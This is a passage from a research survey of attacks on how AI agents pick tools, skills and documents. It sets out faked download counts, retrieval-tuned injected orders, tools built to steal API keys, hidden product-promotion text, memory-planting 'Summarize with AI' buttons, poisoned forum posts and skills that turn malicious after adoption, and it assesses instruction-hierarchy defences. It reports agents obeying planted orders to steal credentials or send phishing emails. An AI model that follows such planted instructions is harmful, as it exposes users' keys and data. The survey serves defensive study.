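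Usman also tested OpenAI's Codex agent with three versions of GPT-5.6. With 45 documents, none of the 18 combinations of version and decision showed a significant effect after correction for multiple tests, and the largest effect was −0.40. Five documents often moved these agents much more than 45 did, so the long test doesn't show that they ignore selection. For the version called Luna, the effects with five documents ranged from −0.65 to −0.75 across the six decisions. All five documents in the short test favoured one side, while ten of the 45 in the long test were neutral, which may account for some of the difference. The short test also looks more like ordinary retrieval, which often returns only five or ten results.

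The study covers one subject, and one of the models tested as an agent also wrote all the evidence. No human readers checked that the opposing posts were equally good, and the agents could only choose among three answers. Real reviews or medical papers could produce larger or smaller effects.

A large Δ does not prove that something has gone wrong, since agents are meant to update on evidence. It measures how much the selection influenced a decision, not which decision was right. Even a balanced selection moved the models' answers by an average of 0.12 to 0.48 from what they recommended with no documents. Under the criterion used earlier, the travel site's selection is poisoned if it leads the agent to a flight that the user would have refused after seeing the missing reviews.

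*Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026) considers a somewhat more powerful attacker, who arranges true material into new posts that suggest a conclusion without stating it. For example, one set of posts about the 2014 siege of a Sydney café mentioned hostages and a count of 13 people. The agent concluded that there were 13 hostages, although none of the posts stated that these people were hostages.

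The experiments used 1,090 rumours from six news events, and 12 of 14 models accepted the suggested claim in more than 65% of trials. Because a rumour can turn out to be true, these rates measure how often agents accepted a claim that the posts did not establish. A majority vote among five agents still accepted more than half of the claims, because all five had read the same posts. For one event, the full method succeeded in 77% of trials, compared with 27% when the posts were generated from a single prompt.

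Leaving out the step that arranged and ordered the material also reduced acceptance. That step did more than reorder finished posts, so this doesn't contradict Usman's result on order. Order may also matter more in a news story, where readers infer what caused what, than in a set of separate opinions.

### Download counts, stars and familiar names

Catalogues also rank entries by signals outside their descriptions, and attackers can fake these. *Hijacking trust*, by the security company Silverfort, documents a case from ClawHub in March 2026. At the time, skills with more downloads ranked higher in the registry's search results. ClawHub limited how often one person's downloads counted, but Silverfort's researchers found an unprotected function that increased the count directly.

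They published a working skill for managing Outlook email and calendars, with hidden code that sent them the user's name and network domain. They then faked more than 20,000 downloads, and within minutes the skill ranked first in its category. Over the next six days it ran about 3,900 times in more than 50 cities, including at several public companies. OpenClaw's developers fixed the flaw within 24 hours of the report.

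Silverfort also asked an OpenClaw agent to find a skill for email and calendar tasks. The agent picked the planted skill and said it had the highest score. That score combined the skill's relevance to the search with its number of downloads, so the false downloads raised a number that appeared neutral. Silverfort made only one request and did not repeat it with the true download count, so the agent might have picked the skill even without the false downloads. The 3,900 runs also have no comparison group, and one user may account for many of them.

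This was the second such demonstration within a few months. The Stack reported that the security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly had inflated his own skill's download count to over 4,000 when the assistant was still called Clawdbot. The skill, which contained a deliberately harmless backdoor, reached the top of the download chart, and developers in seven countries installed it.

*Social Proof is in the Pudding* (Shen and Sood, 2026) provides good evidence on the other side, from two randomised experiments on human developers. In the first, Shen and Sood chose 100 of 622 new Python packages and raised their GitHub star counts, partly by buying stars. The median package gained 19 or 69 stars relative to the others, depending on the group. In the second, they raised the median download count of other packages from about 20 to 100. Neither change had a detectable effect on later downloads after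 three months.

A popularity figure can impress whoever reads it and can move an entry up the list. Shen and Sood kept their changes small enough that the packages would not appear on GitHub's trending page, so they mainly tested the effect on readers. On ClawHub, the false downloads also changed the ranking. In experiments by Faghih and colleagues, claiming many users in a tool's description had little effect on the agent's choice. Fake popularity may therefore do most of its harm by raising an entry's ranking, although much larger numbers than Shen and Sood's might also persuade people.

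ClawHub has since reduced the weight of downloads. According to OpenClaw's *HTTP API*, search results now depend on embedding similarity, extra credit for exact name matches, and a small, capped popularity bonus. The bonus is logarithmic, so going from 10 downloads to 100 counts about as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000. This limits the value of faking a huge total, but a modest number of fake downloads can still help a new skill. The credit for name matches also gives attackers more reason to choose names that people search for.

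Real attacks already rely heavily on familiar names. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) attributes 54.1% of the confirmed malicious skills in its sample to one actor, who used templates to impersonate known brands. In November, ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) described a campaign uncovered by the company AIR Security. Since July, an attacker had been publishing supposedly improved copies of popular skills that also installed a password-stealing program. One copy was still listed in a skill directory as having passed three security audits. The copies kept the original functions, so users had little reason to suspect them, according to IT之家's *速查：专盯AI Skills的新型攻击肆虐网络，超480个开源仓库沦陷* (2026). Five of the malicious repositories had 2,482 stars between them, and the researchers suspect that the attacker inflated the number.

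Attackers can exploit skill names that models invent. *Skills That Don't Exist* (2026) tested 12 combinations of models and settings with 15,000 prompts and found that between 6.5% and 62% of the recommended skill names did not exist. Models often repeated the same invented names, so an attacker could register one and wait for agents to recommend it. A check for names that resemble real ones would probably miss such a skill, because the typical invented name was six character edits from the nearest real one.

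Genuine popularity is not much reassurance either. In *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (2026), skills flagged for security problems had a median of 1,154 downloads, compared with 1,041 for the whole registry. Automated copying inflates download counts, but installation counts, which are less distorted, showed the same pattern. A flagged skill is not necessarily malicious, but these figures give an agent no reason to treat a high download count as a sign of safety. Attackers can also publish a harmless copy of a skill and add malicious code after it has gained downloads. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* describes cloned skills used this way, including one family that reached 1.7 million downloads.

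## Attacks that combine the two or fall between them

The attackers behind the cloned skills described above first needed agents and users to choose the skills, then used instructions in them to steal credentials. Fairer selection would interrupt the theft at the first step, and a model that resists the skills' instructions would interrupt it at the second. The table applies the three earlier tests to five such mixed cases.

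| Attack | Works without its orders | Works under a fair choice | Every action proper |
|---|---|---|---|
| An email tuned to rank high in searches contains an order to steal files | No | No | No |
| A tool attracts the agent, then gives orders in its output | The agent still calls the tool | Less often | No |
| Hidden text orders an assistant to recommend a product | Sometimes | No | Yes |
| A forum comment recommends a product that doesn't exist | Yes | Yes for pages, no for products | Yes |
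| A skill turns malicious after people adopt it | No | Often | No |

### Injected orders that the retriever has to find

An instruction hidden in a mailbox has no effect unless the retriever returns the email that contains it. Many tests of prompt injection skip this step and put the instruction directly into the model's context. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (USENIX Security 2026), Chang, Bao and colleagues included it. They added a malicious text to each of 11 standard document collections and ran ordinary queries. Without further changes to the text, the retriever never returned it among the top five results. An instruction to ignore other sources has little in common with a question about travel expenses, for example, so their embeddings are far apart.

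Chang and colleagues therefore put a short prefix x in front of the order D. The prefix only has to win retrieval. With s for the similarity score defined earlier and ‖ for joining two texts, the attacker looks for

max_x s(q, x ‖ D)

among prefixes of a fixed length, usually ten tokens. The search starts with 5,000 random prefixes and scores each one through the embedding model's public interface. It keeps the best fifth, makes their tokens more likely in the next draw, and repeats this for 30 rounds. With OpenAI's embedding model, the whole search costs about $0.21 per target query.

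On seven of the 11 collections, five to ten tokens were enough for near-perfect retrieval. The harder collections needed about 15 tokens for retrieval rates typically above 80%. The size of the collection made no visible difference. Success depended on how closely the fifth-best legitimate document matched the query, because the malicious text has to outrank that document. In a collection of 8.8 million passages, the document's average similarity to the query was 0.82 when the attack failed and 0.75 when it worked. ToolFlood's attacker likewise competes only with the legitimate tools nearest to the request.

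The attacker also needs a good guess at the embedding model. Prefixes tuned on any of seven other models reached the top five results with OpenAI's model at most 30% of the time.

Chang and colleagues then tested complete attacks on agents that answered questions using a collection of real company emails. The table shows success rates on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. In the last column, the malicious email began with the tuned prefix and a copy of the user's question, and the retriever returned it at least 98% of the time.

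| Attacker's aim | Order placed directly in context | Order retrieved from the mailbox |
|---|---|---|
| Make one agent give a fixed answer | 4% | 16% |
| Make one agent put a phishing link in an email | 77% | 84% |
| Make one agent send phishing emails to all contacts | 100% | 98% |
| Make one agent run a script that steals login keys | 2% | 2% |
| Make a team of agents run such a script | 58% | 80% |

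Retrieval almost always worked, so the differences between the rows come from whether the agents carried out the order. GPT-4o seldom ran the script when working alone. In the team, the agent that ran code received it from another agent and never saw the email. Chang and colleagues suggest that this is why it trusted the code. Each rate is based on ten questions with five runs each, so the smaller differences mean little.

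For this attack, the two chains of probabilities from earlier merge into one:

P(harm) = P(retrieved) × P(obeyed | retrieved) × P(harm | obeyed)

A defence can act on any factor. If a better retriever returned the email only one time in ten, the risk would fall about tenfold, even if the model followed every instruction it read. But Chang and colleagues found no simple change to retrieval that gave lasting protection. Rewording the user's query lowered the retrieval rate by less than ten percentage points on most collections, and an attacker who tuned the prefix on several wordings recovered the loss. They did not test systems that combine embeddings with keyword search or that rank the results a second time. On present evidence, the user's protection depends mostly on the model's resistance to malicious instructions and on limits to what an agent may do after reading an email.

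### Tools that attract first and give orders later

A malicious tool can do both jobs itself, the first through its description and the second through its output. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A2M*, tuned both. A language model first writes names and descriptions in five persuasive styles, such as claims of official status or of covering every need, and the attacker keeps those that win calls in trial runs. The attacker then works on the output. After each trial, one model reads the record of the agent's steps and diagnoses why the attack fell short, and another rewrites the tool. The aim is

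max_t P_sel(t) · E_man(t)

where P_sel(t) is the chance that the agent calls tool t, and E_man(t) is the average score for how far the tool's output steers the agent once it has done so.

Li and colleagues tuned the attack on the model GLM-4.6, using 95 everyday tasks. GLM-4.6 called the malicious tool in 93.6% of tasks on average. The attack had four aims. Three were to steal a secret key to a paid service, add the attacker's server to the agent's settings, and make the user's task fail, and the attack fully achieved these in 74.4% of tasks on average. The fourth was waste, and the attack raised the cost of a task to 32.4 times normal. On four other models, without new tuning, the agents called the tool in 63.6% of tasks, the attack succeeded in 24.5%, and the cost rose to 2.7 times normal.

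The averages hide a large difference between aims.

| Model | Called the tool (key theft) | Gave up the key | Called the tool (task failure) | Failed the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 95.1% | 65.9% | 100.0% | 92.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 81.1% | 35.1% | 70.7% | 56.1% |
| Qwen3-Max | 67.6% | 18.9% | 73.2% | 48.8% |
| Kimi-K2 | 40.5% | 10.8% | 58.5% | 39.0% |
| GPT-5 | 64.9% | 0.0% | 68.3% | 22.0% |

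GPT-5 called the tool in about two thirds of the key-theft tasks but never gave up the key. Resisting suspicious orders did not make it better at judging tools. It was less successful against attempts to make the task fail, perhaps because a tool can cause failure by returning plausible false data, without making a strange request. But some of these failures may have had other causes. A language model judged whether the attack had caused them, and the five models completed only 47% to 76% of tasks even without an attack.

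The calling rates may also be higher than they would be with a large catalogue. The agents received the relevant tools directly, so the malicious tool did not have to get past a retriever, and at least in the cost measurements it replaced an honest one.

Li and colleagues also tested a defence that labels tool output as untrusted and local files as confidential, then checks each further tool call against those labels. On GLM-4.6, it reduced key theft from 65.9% to 20.6%, but the agent still called the malicious tool in 82.4% of tasks. The defence greatly helps someone whose keys are on the computer. It does much less for the traveller in the flight example, because the thief gets the passport number from the booking itself and doesn't need a further tool call.

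### Orders that only ask to be picked

Some attackers inject instructions just to sell a product. Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024), in *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, made web pages for invented cameras and asked Microsoft's Bing Copilot to recommend one. When one page contained hidden text telling the assistant to mention only that page's camera, Copilot recommended it 2.5 times as often as a comparable one. When the invented cameras competed with real ones from established brands, hidden instructions raised the invented cameras' recommendation rate from 34.0% to 59.4%, compared with 57.9% for the real ones.

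Each request named the researchers' website, so their pages did not have to rank high in an ordinary search. In a separate test, Nestaas and colleagues added a footnote to their laboratory's GitHub page, which already ranked high in searches for the laboratory. The footnote presented GitHub as the only reliable source about the laboratory's work. When asked about the laboratory, OpenAI's GPT-4 Omni and the search assistant Perplexity repeated the claim. Copilot and Perplexity also often failed to cite the laboratory's main website, although it was the top search result.

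In search, explicit orders to the assistant worked best, but greeting it by name and praising the product was sometimes enough. When GPT-4 and Claude chose among tools, ordinary praise had little effect, but wildly exaggerated claims worked without any order. A filter for orders would have stopped the explicit ones in search but missed the exaggerated claims. *MCPXKIT* (2025) describes an attack that combines a false claim with an order. In the malicious tool's description, the attacker calls the usual method obsolete and directs the agent to a different tool. Agents switched in over 80% of trials, although each test had only ten runs. The false claim might be enough even without the order.

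Nestaas and colleagues also tested what happens when rivals copy the attack. With four competing products, each seller gained by adding hidden instructions, whatever the others did. But when all four did so, the assistants recommended every product less often than if none had, and Claude 3 Opus, the model behind Perplexity in one of these tests, often refused to recommend anything. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which choices that are sensible for each party leave all of them worse off. A seller who abstains loses sales, so a remedy probably has to come from the platform or the model's developer.

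If a language model ranks the search results, instructions inserted in a document can change the ranking. Many search systems fetch candidates with a method that needs little computation and then have a language model compare them. In *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) inserted two kinds of text into documents that such rankers had passed over. One told the ranker to name the document as the most relevant, and the other redefined relevance to suit the document. Larger models were generally easier to manipulate, perhaps because they follow instructions better. *Encoder-decoder* models, in which one network reads the whole input before another writes the answer, resisted well. However, the two tested have only 0.8 and 3 billion parameters, so size and training could explain part of the result.

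In a second experiment, Yin and colleagues measured the damage to whole rankings. They inserted the text into every irrelevant candidate, which is closer to a worst case than to an attack by one dishonest seller. Attacks with a high success rate on individual documents did not always make the whole ranking much worse.

A language model that ranks documents can follow instructions inside them, unlike a retriever that only compares embeddings, so training the model to resist those instructions might protect document selection. It is unclear how a second ranking would affect the emails of Chang and colleagues. The ranker might place an email lower because it opens with ten odd tokens, or it might follow the instructions inside.

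### Orders planted in an assistant's memory

Ordinary companies already try to win recommendations this way. In February, Microsoft (2026) described web pages with a button labelled "Summarize with AI". The button opens the visitor's own assistant with a prefilled prompt to summarize the page and also to remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant saves that to its memory, it may favour the company weeks later, when the user asks for advice about something else.

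Over 60 days, Microsoft's security researchers found 50 such prompts in links that passed through email. They came from 31 real businesses, including health and finance sites, and one promoted a security vendor. Free software provides the buttons ready-made. Microsoft has a commercial interest in these findings because it sells security products as well as an assistant. It counted only attempts, gave no success rate, and said that results varied between assistants and over time.

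As with the cameras, this attack uses an instruction to get something selected. But the hidden text on the camera page reached the assistant in a search result, while the text behind the button arrives as the user's own message. An instruction hierarchy gives user messages authority, so a model that followed it perfectly might still save the entry to memory. The application is better placed to act because it can tell that the prompt came from a link. It could show the user the full text before sending it and ask for consent before writing to memory. Once the entry is saved, each later recommendation looks legitimate, and the user has to find and delete the entry.

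### False recommendations on public pages

An attacker may not need to give the agent any instructions. *Deep-research agents* split a question into many web searches and write a report with citations from the results. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, found that these searches repeatedly return the same few pages that anyone can edit or comment on, such as Reddit threads. They ran 176 questions on 11 topics through three open systems. Pages of this kind made up 17% to 23% of the results. On at least ten topics, every system retrieved at least one of them for several different questions.

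Their attack, WARP, exploits this. If Q is a set of related questions and R_A(q) the pages that agent A retrieves for question q, the attacker looks for an editable page u with a high value of

ρ_A(u;Q) = (1/|Q|) Σ_{q∈Q} 1[u ∈ R_A(q)]

which is the share of the questions for which the agent retrieves that page. The attacker then adds a short recommendation for something that doesn't exist, such as an invented restaurant. Zhang and colleagues inserted the text into the search results on their own computers, so no false claim reached the live web. The additions were about 13 words long, on a single page for each topic.

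| System | Retrieved the altered page | Named the invented product, if it retrieved the page | Named it in all reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |

The last column is the product of the other two and better measures the risk to someone who asks one of these questions. The widely quoted range of 38% to 51% covers only reports whose agent had retrieved the altered page. When the agents read entire Reddit threads and the attacker had added about 130 words to each of three threads, the corresponding range was 30% to 53%, although the additions made up less than 4% of what the agents read.

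The attack's success depended heavily on the subject. When a system had retrieved the altered page, its report mentioned an invented roadside-assistance service in 45% to 100% of cases, depending on the system, and an invented cryptocurrency in 0% to 30%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the model is more sceptical about unknown currencies. All three systems used GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model, and newer models may be less susceptible. The researchers could not test the commercial services without publishing false claims. Google's Gemini Deep Research took 12.1% of its citations from pages with user content, compared with 0.4% for OpenAI's equivalent, so the two may differ widely in exposure.

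After a draft of the study became public, moderators of a forum on medical supplements reported that promoters were already targeting it. Zhang and colleagues then asked Co-STORM 460 questions about supplements. One altered search result led it to recommend a nonexistent compound in 10% of all reports.

WARP is hard to classify because it involves two choices. The search engine chose the Reddit page fairly, since the attacker did nothing to its rank, so fair page selection does not prevent the attack. The agent's choice of restaurant was unfair because it relied on a lie. The user had asked for a recommendation, so this is poisoned selection carried out through a false claim. The added sentence does tell readers to "choose" the restaurant, but it is addressed to diners, as an advertisement would be, and the attack works even if the agent does not mistake it for a command.

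A defence against injected instructions would therefore find little to act on. A common filter discards text to which a language model assigns a low probability, but the false recommendations were more fluent than real forum posts, so the filter would have removed the real posts first. Blocking eight large platforms that host user content stops attacks through those sites. Doing so lowered the quality of Co-STORM's reports by only 0.04 points on a five-point scale, although Zhang and colleagues doubt that the scale captures the loss of first-hand experience. An agent could also look for a second, independent source before it recommends anything. That would catch an invented restaurant mentioned on one page, but it would be less effective against an attacker who edits several pages or promotes a bad product that exists.

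### Skills that change after people adopt them

In the remaining cases, the attacker's option deserves to be chosen at first, or appears to. In June, The Hacker News (2026) reported on a demonstration by the security firm AIR, which published a skill for building web pages with a Google design tool. To make the skill look trustworthy, AIR had it added to a GitHub collection with about 36,000 stars, so it appeared under the collection's star count. An Instagram advertisement then brought in marketers and designers.

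The skill's files contained nothing harmful. They directed the agent to a web page for instructions on installing a component. AIR controlled the page, which at first led to Google's real documentation. Scanners from Cisco, NVIDIA and the skill directory skills.sh read only the files and passed the skill. After people had installed it, AIR replaced the page with instructions to download and run a script. The script sent AIR the user's email address and did nothing else.

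AIR says it reached about 26,000 agents this way. *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) also attributes the number to AIR, and nobody else has confirmed it. AIR was about to launch its own managed marketplace for skills, so it had a reason to make the problem look large. There is better evidence for the weakness itself. The Hacker News notes that three weeks earlier, the security firm Trail of Bits had got malicious skills past the scanners of ClawHub, Cisco and skills.sh.

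The criminals behind the cloned skills reported in August were just as patient. The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* describes look-alikes of real skills on skills.sh with slightly different names. The attackers later added instructions telling agents to collect login keys, cloud passwords and database credentials and send them away. The security vendor Zenity Labs reported 1.7 million installs for one family of clones, but it stresses that this is a count of installs, not people, and it could not say how many people lost data. According to TechRadar, Zenity also found hundreds of empty skill names that someone had reserved, apparently for later attacks. Vercel, which runs the directory, and Microsoft removed the skills that Zenity identified, but installed copies stay on users' computers until the users delete them.

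Checks made when a skill is selected come too early to catch this attack. A careful reviewer who read the skill's files in the first week would have found nothing wrong, and a fair random draw would still have given the skill its share of users. Resistance to injected instructions also helps less than usual, because an agent is supposed to follow the skills its user installs. AIR's script came from a web page, which has no authority of its own under an instruction hierarchy, but the trusted skill contained an instruction to follow the page.

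Pinning a skill to its installed version, so that any change needs a new review, would protect users who had installed a clean copy of one of the cloned skills. It would not have stopped AIR, because the skill's own files never changed. To stop AIR, the agent's software would have to review the pages the skill directs the agent to every time the agent fetches them, or run anything the agent downloads in an environment without access to files or passwords.

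## Whether instruction-hierarchy training helps against selection attacks

In the tests by Li and colleagues, GPT-5 resisted key theft but still often called the malicious tool. Developers teach models an instruction hierarchy so that they resist planted instructions. If this training also improved how models choose tools, agents would already have some protection against poisoned selection.

### What the training rewards

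*The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) introduced the method. It ranks the developer's system message above the user's message, and the user's message above tool output. A lower-ranked instruction is *aligned* if it has the same goal as the higher-ranked ones, and the model should follow it. The model should ignore a misaligned instruction, or refuse if it can't otherwise continue.

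"The Instruction Hierarchy" treats every instruction in web pages and other tool output as misaligned. A second model was trained to plant instructions in search results and was rewarded for misleading the target model. GPT-3.5 Turbo was then trained to give the answer it would have given without the planted text. Some planted instructions told the model to link to a particular website, so the training covered some promotional instructions.

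*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) used only two ranks. The application sends a *prompt*, which the model should obey, and *data*, which it should only process. Reserved markers separate the two, and a filter removes those markers from the data so that an attacker can't forge them. The researchers trained on ordinary instructions with known answers and left half of the examples unchanged. In the other half, if an example had a data part, they added an instruction from a randomly chosen example to that part and kept the original answer as the correct one. Handwritten injections then succeeded at most 2% of the time on two models with 7 billion parameters.

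This training shows the model good answers but never a bad one. Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, added the bad answer. Each training example has an input x containing a planted instruction, a good answer y_w that responds to the real instruction, and a bad answer y_l that responds to the planted one. Training minimises

L = −log σ( β log [π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log [π_θ(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)] )

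where π_θ is the model in training, π_ref is a frozen copy from before training, σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model may move from the copy. The loss falls as the good answer becomes more likely relative to the bad one. On two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, the strongest computer-optimised injections succeeded 1% and 8% of the time, compared with 27% and 45% under StruQ. *Meta-SecAlign* (2025) extends the method to larger models. On Qwen3.6-27B, it cut the success of injections in AgentDojo, a set of simulated agent tasks, from 26.7% to 2.2%, while the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 89.7% to 87.6%.

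OpenAI returned to the subject in March 2026. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, state the hierarchy as a rule about permitted replies. Start with the set B_0 of all possible replies and go down the ranks, from system to developer to user to tool. If C_i is the set of replies that satisfy the instructions at rank i, then

B_i = B_{i−1} ∩ C_i if the two sets overlap, and B_i = B_{i−1} otherwise.

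The model should therefore follow a lower-ranked instruction when it is compatible with everything above it, and ignore it when it isn't.

The training uses simple tasks, each with a high-ranked rule that a short program can check, such as never revealing a certain PIN. An attacking model then writes a lower-ranked message meant to make the target break the rule. It tests drafts on the current version of the target and revises them based on the results, within a fixed number of attempts. The target gets a reward whenever it follows the rule. Some tasks contain requests that only look forbidden, such as one for a password that the developer has said is not confidential, and the target fails these tasks if it refuses. The table shows the effect on GPT-5-Mini.

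| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average robustness on 16 hierarchy and injection tests | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| Resisted OpenAI's internal injection test | 44% | 100% |
| Resisted CyberSecEval 2, a public test | 88% | 91% |
| Tasks in which paid human attackers succeeded | 36.2% | 11.7% |
| Unsafe behaviour when given a safety policy | 6.6% | 0.7% |
| Preferred to OpenAI's older o1 model in chat | 71% | 66% |

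The perfect score is for a fixed set of attacks. When Guo and colleagues trained an attacking model against the finished version, the attacker's success rate rose steadily.

### The argument that it cannot help

All of these methods teach a model to disregard lower-ranked instructions that conflict with higher-ranked ones. A selection attack such as a false promise of low fares contains no instruction and conflicts with nothing the user asked for, so it should not trigger the behavior the model learned.

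Under the permitted-reply rule, the request for a refundable flight to Lisbon limits replies to those that help book one, which include a call to any of the five flight tools. The thief's tool description promises the lowest fares, but that promise imposes no requirement on the reply, so its C_i contains every reply and the permitted set stays the same. The rule therefore gives no reason to prefer one of the five tools over another.

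Suppose the thief's tool description orders the agent to use that tool for every flight. Calling the tool would satisfy both the order and the user's request, so under a literal reading of the rule, the model should obey. Under the stricter policy that Wallace and colleagues applied to web pages, the model would reject the order but would still have to choose among five permitted tools.

SecAlign's loss has the same limitation. It trains the model to prefer a response to the user's instruction (y_w) over a response to the attacker's (y_l). In a selection attack, both can be a call to the thief's tool. If they are identical, the two terms inside σ cancel and the loss equals log 2 whatever the model does, so training on the example doesn't change the model. A developer could instead label a booking through an honest tool as the good answer, but would first have to know which tools are honest.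 Injection training doesn't require this knowledge because the researchers plant the bad instruction themselves.

Newer research still concentrates on conflicts between instructions. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the hierarchy to five ranks and penalises violations near the top more heavily. Extra ranks settle more of these conflicts, but they don't help a model compare two claims in tool descriptions.

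The argument is based on what the training directly rewards. It could still fail in practice if selection attacks usually contain instructions, or if the training has broader effects on the model than its designers intended.

### ToolHijacker against StruQ and SecAlign

Shi and colleagues tested their selection attack, ToolHijacker, on models trained with StruQ and SecAlign. They used the same catalogues and tasks as before, and the table shows how often the agent picked the attacker's tool.

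| Training | Catalogue | Language-model search | Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| StruQ | MetaTool | 99.7% | 98.3% |
| StruQ | ToolBench | 92.7% | 95.1% |
| SecAlign | MetaTool | 96.7% | 88.7% |
| SecAlign | ToolBench | 90.4% | 87.4% |

Part of the shortfall on ToolBench comes from the retriever, which returned the attacker's tool for only 95% to 97% of requests. When the retriever returned the tool, the StruQ model picked it at least about 97% of the time in all four settings. The attacker had prepared the tool descriptions on other models, so the attack wasn't tuned against the defences.

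Shi and colleagues say that their tool descriptions contain no obvious instructions, but Dai and colleagues found explicit commands when they ran the attack themselves. The method makes such commands likely because the search starts from a sentence that orders the model to output the tool's name, and the attacking model is then instructed to use firm language, tell the agent always to choose the tool, and put key words in capitals. Jawad and Brunel describe ToolHijacker's text as typically in the style of prompt injection, unlike the seemingly harmless descriptions of the Attractive Metadata Attack.

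If many of the descriptions did contain orders, the models failed at something close to what they had been trained to do. They may have failed because of where the text appeared. A StruQ model is trained to ignore instructions only in the data part of its input. Shi and colleagues build the selection prompt as a single string and don't say which part of it they marked as data. If the whole string went into the prompt part, the models had been trained to follow any instructions in it, and the experiment is weak evidence about either defence.

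The training examples suggest another reason. Their planted instructions came from random, unrelated tasks, so a model could learn to ignore only off-topic text, and a tool description written for a selection attack is always on topic. Chen and colleagues found a related weakness in StruQ when a language model wrote the injections and revised them after each failure. These injections succeeded 9% of the time on one model and 36% on the other. In 68% of them, the planted instruction was close in meaning to the user's real one, and they suspect that StruQ doesn't fully generalise to such cases.

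The models were also small and old. The StruQ and SecAlign papers cover only models of 7 or 8 billion parameters from 2023 and 2024, which were trained on single questions and answers and not on using tools. Shi and colleagues found that both kinds of training lowered the attack's success somewhat compared with versions that had no fine-tuning, SecAlign more than StruQ. Some of that drop could come from descriptions that contained orders. The experiment shows that this training left the agents almost completely exposed, but not whether the cause was the lack of orders, the placement of the text or the weakness of the models.

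### Where tool descriptions rank

The placement of tool descriptions matters beyond this experiment. Wallace and colleagues list the available tools in the system message, which has the highest rank, and Guo and colleagues also place tool definitions there. Tool outputs have the lowest rank, even though the same stranger may have written both the description and the output. In the flight example, the thief's words would have the developer's authority in the tool description but none in the tool's output.

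Assuming that an attacker cannot change the list of tools made sense when developers wrote their own tools, but it doesn't suit an open catalogue. Recent work still makes this assumption. *RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026) presents a new training method from October, and its threat model treats tool outputs as the only part of the context from outside the agent's trusted boundary, so the attacker cannot change the list of tools.

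What a model learns about one position may not carry over to another. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) tested planted orders meant to take effect after a later event, such as an ordinary message from the user. In a 70-billion-parameter model, SecAlign-style training cut the success rate of orders that called for immediate action from 18.7% to zero. But 11.8% of the delayed attacks succeeded against the trained model, all of them at the later turn. By then the order was part of the conversation's history, and the message that triggered it came from the user, whom the model trusts.

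An obvious remedy is to give tool descriptions a lower rank. *Heads of Security* (2026) describes a test layout that did this by accident, which affected the model's ability to call tools. But the low-ranked message also contained the user's request, so the result doesn't show how lowering the rank of the descriptions alone would affect tool calling. An agent has to take some guidance from the descriptions, including which arguments a tool needs.

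### Low authority and high credibility

A lower rank might even make an attacker's claims more convincing. Gros and Gleave (2026) tested the effect of a lower rank in *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs*, using models that judge other models' answers. Developers usually paste the answer into the user's message, where a dishonest answer can manipulate the judge. Gros and Gleave instead presented the answer as the result of a made-up tool call, because tool results have the least authority, and expected the judges to be harder to fool.

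They tested seven models on three judging tasks. For each model, task and layout, an attacking model wrote a text and revised it over seven rounds based on how well it worked on 20 questions. They ran this search 18 times with three attackers and tested the best text from each search on 60 new questions. One task was to mark answers to school mathematics problems as correct or incorrect, and an attack succeeded if the judge marked a text that solved nothing as correct. The table gives the average success rates on this task. The last two columns show the rates when the developer also warned the judge not to trust the answer.

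| Judge | User's message | Tool result | User's message, with warning | Tool result, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 43% | 60% | 2% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 75% | 97% | 65% | 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66% | 91% | 36% | 28% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 57% | 91% | 52% | 85% |
| Gemma-4-26b | 26% | 53% | 34% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-flash | 52% | 80% | 36% | 68% |
| Qwen3-8b | 91% | 100% | 81% | 99% |

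Across all three tasks, there were 60 comparisons between a layout with the tool result and one without. The tool result made the judge clearly easier to fool in 29 of them and clearly harder to fool in one. The individual figures are imprecise because some searches found a very strong attack and others found nothing. GPT-5.4's rise from 43% to 60% could be chance, but the difference between 2% and 63% is far too large to be chance.

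Many of the successful texts claimed that a system had already checked the answer and found it correct. Others imitated an authority and demanded a particular verdict. Gros and Gleave suggest, but did not test, that models learn to believe tool results because tools are often the source of the truth during training. This explanation fits how agents normally work, since a model that doubted every weather report or database entry would be useless.

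An instruction hierarchy ranks sources by their authority to give orders, which is separate from whether their statements are true. A text with no authority may still be highly credible. This is a serious problem when defending against selection attacks, which depend mainly on the model believing false claims. If a platform moved tool descriptions into the tool-output role, the model might become less likely to follow orders in them but more likely to believe their false claims.

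The evidence is weaker for the task most like choosing a tool, in which the judge compares two answers and picks one. In that task, the attacks succeeded at most 13% of the time in every layout on six of the seven models. The attacker didn't know the question and had to use one fixed text against a real answer. The thief's tool has a better chance because its description is written for a known task and describes a working service.

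### The Injection Paradox

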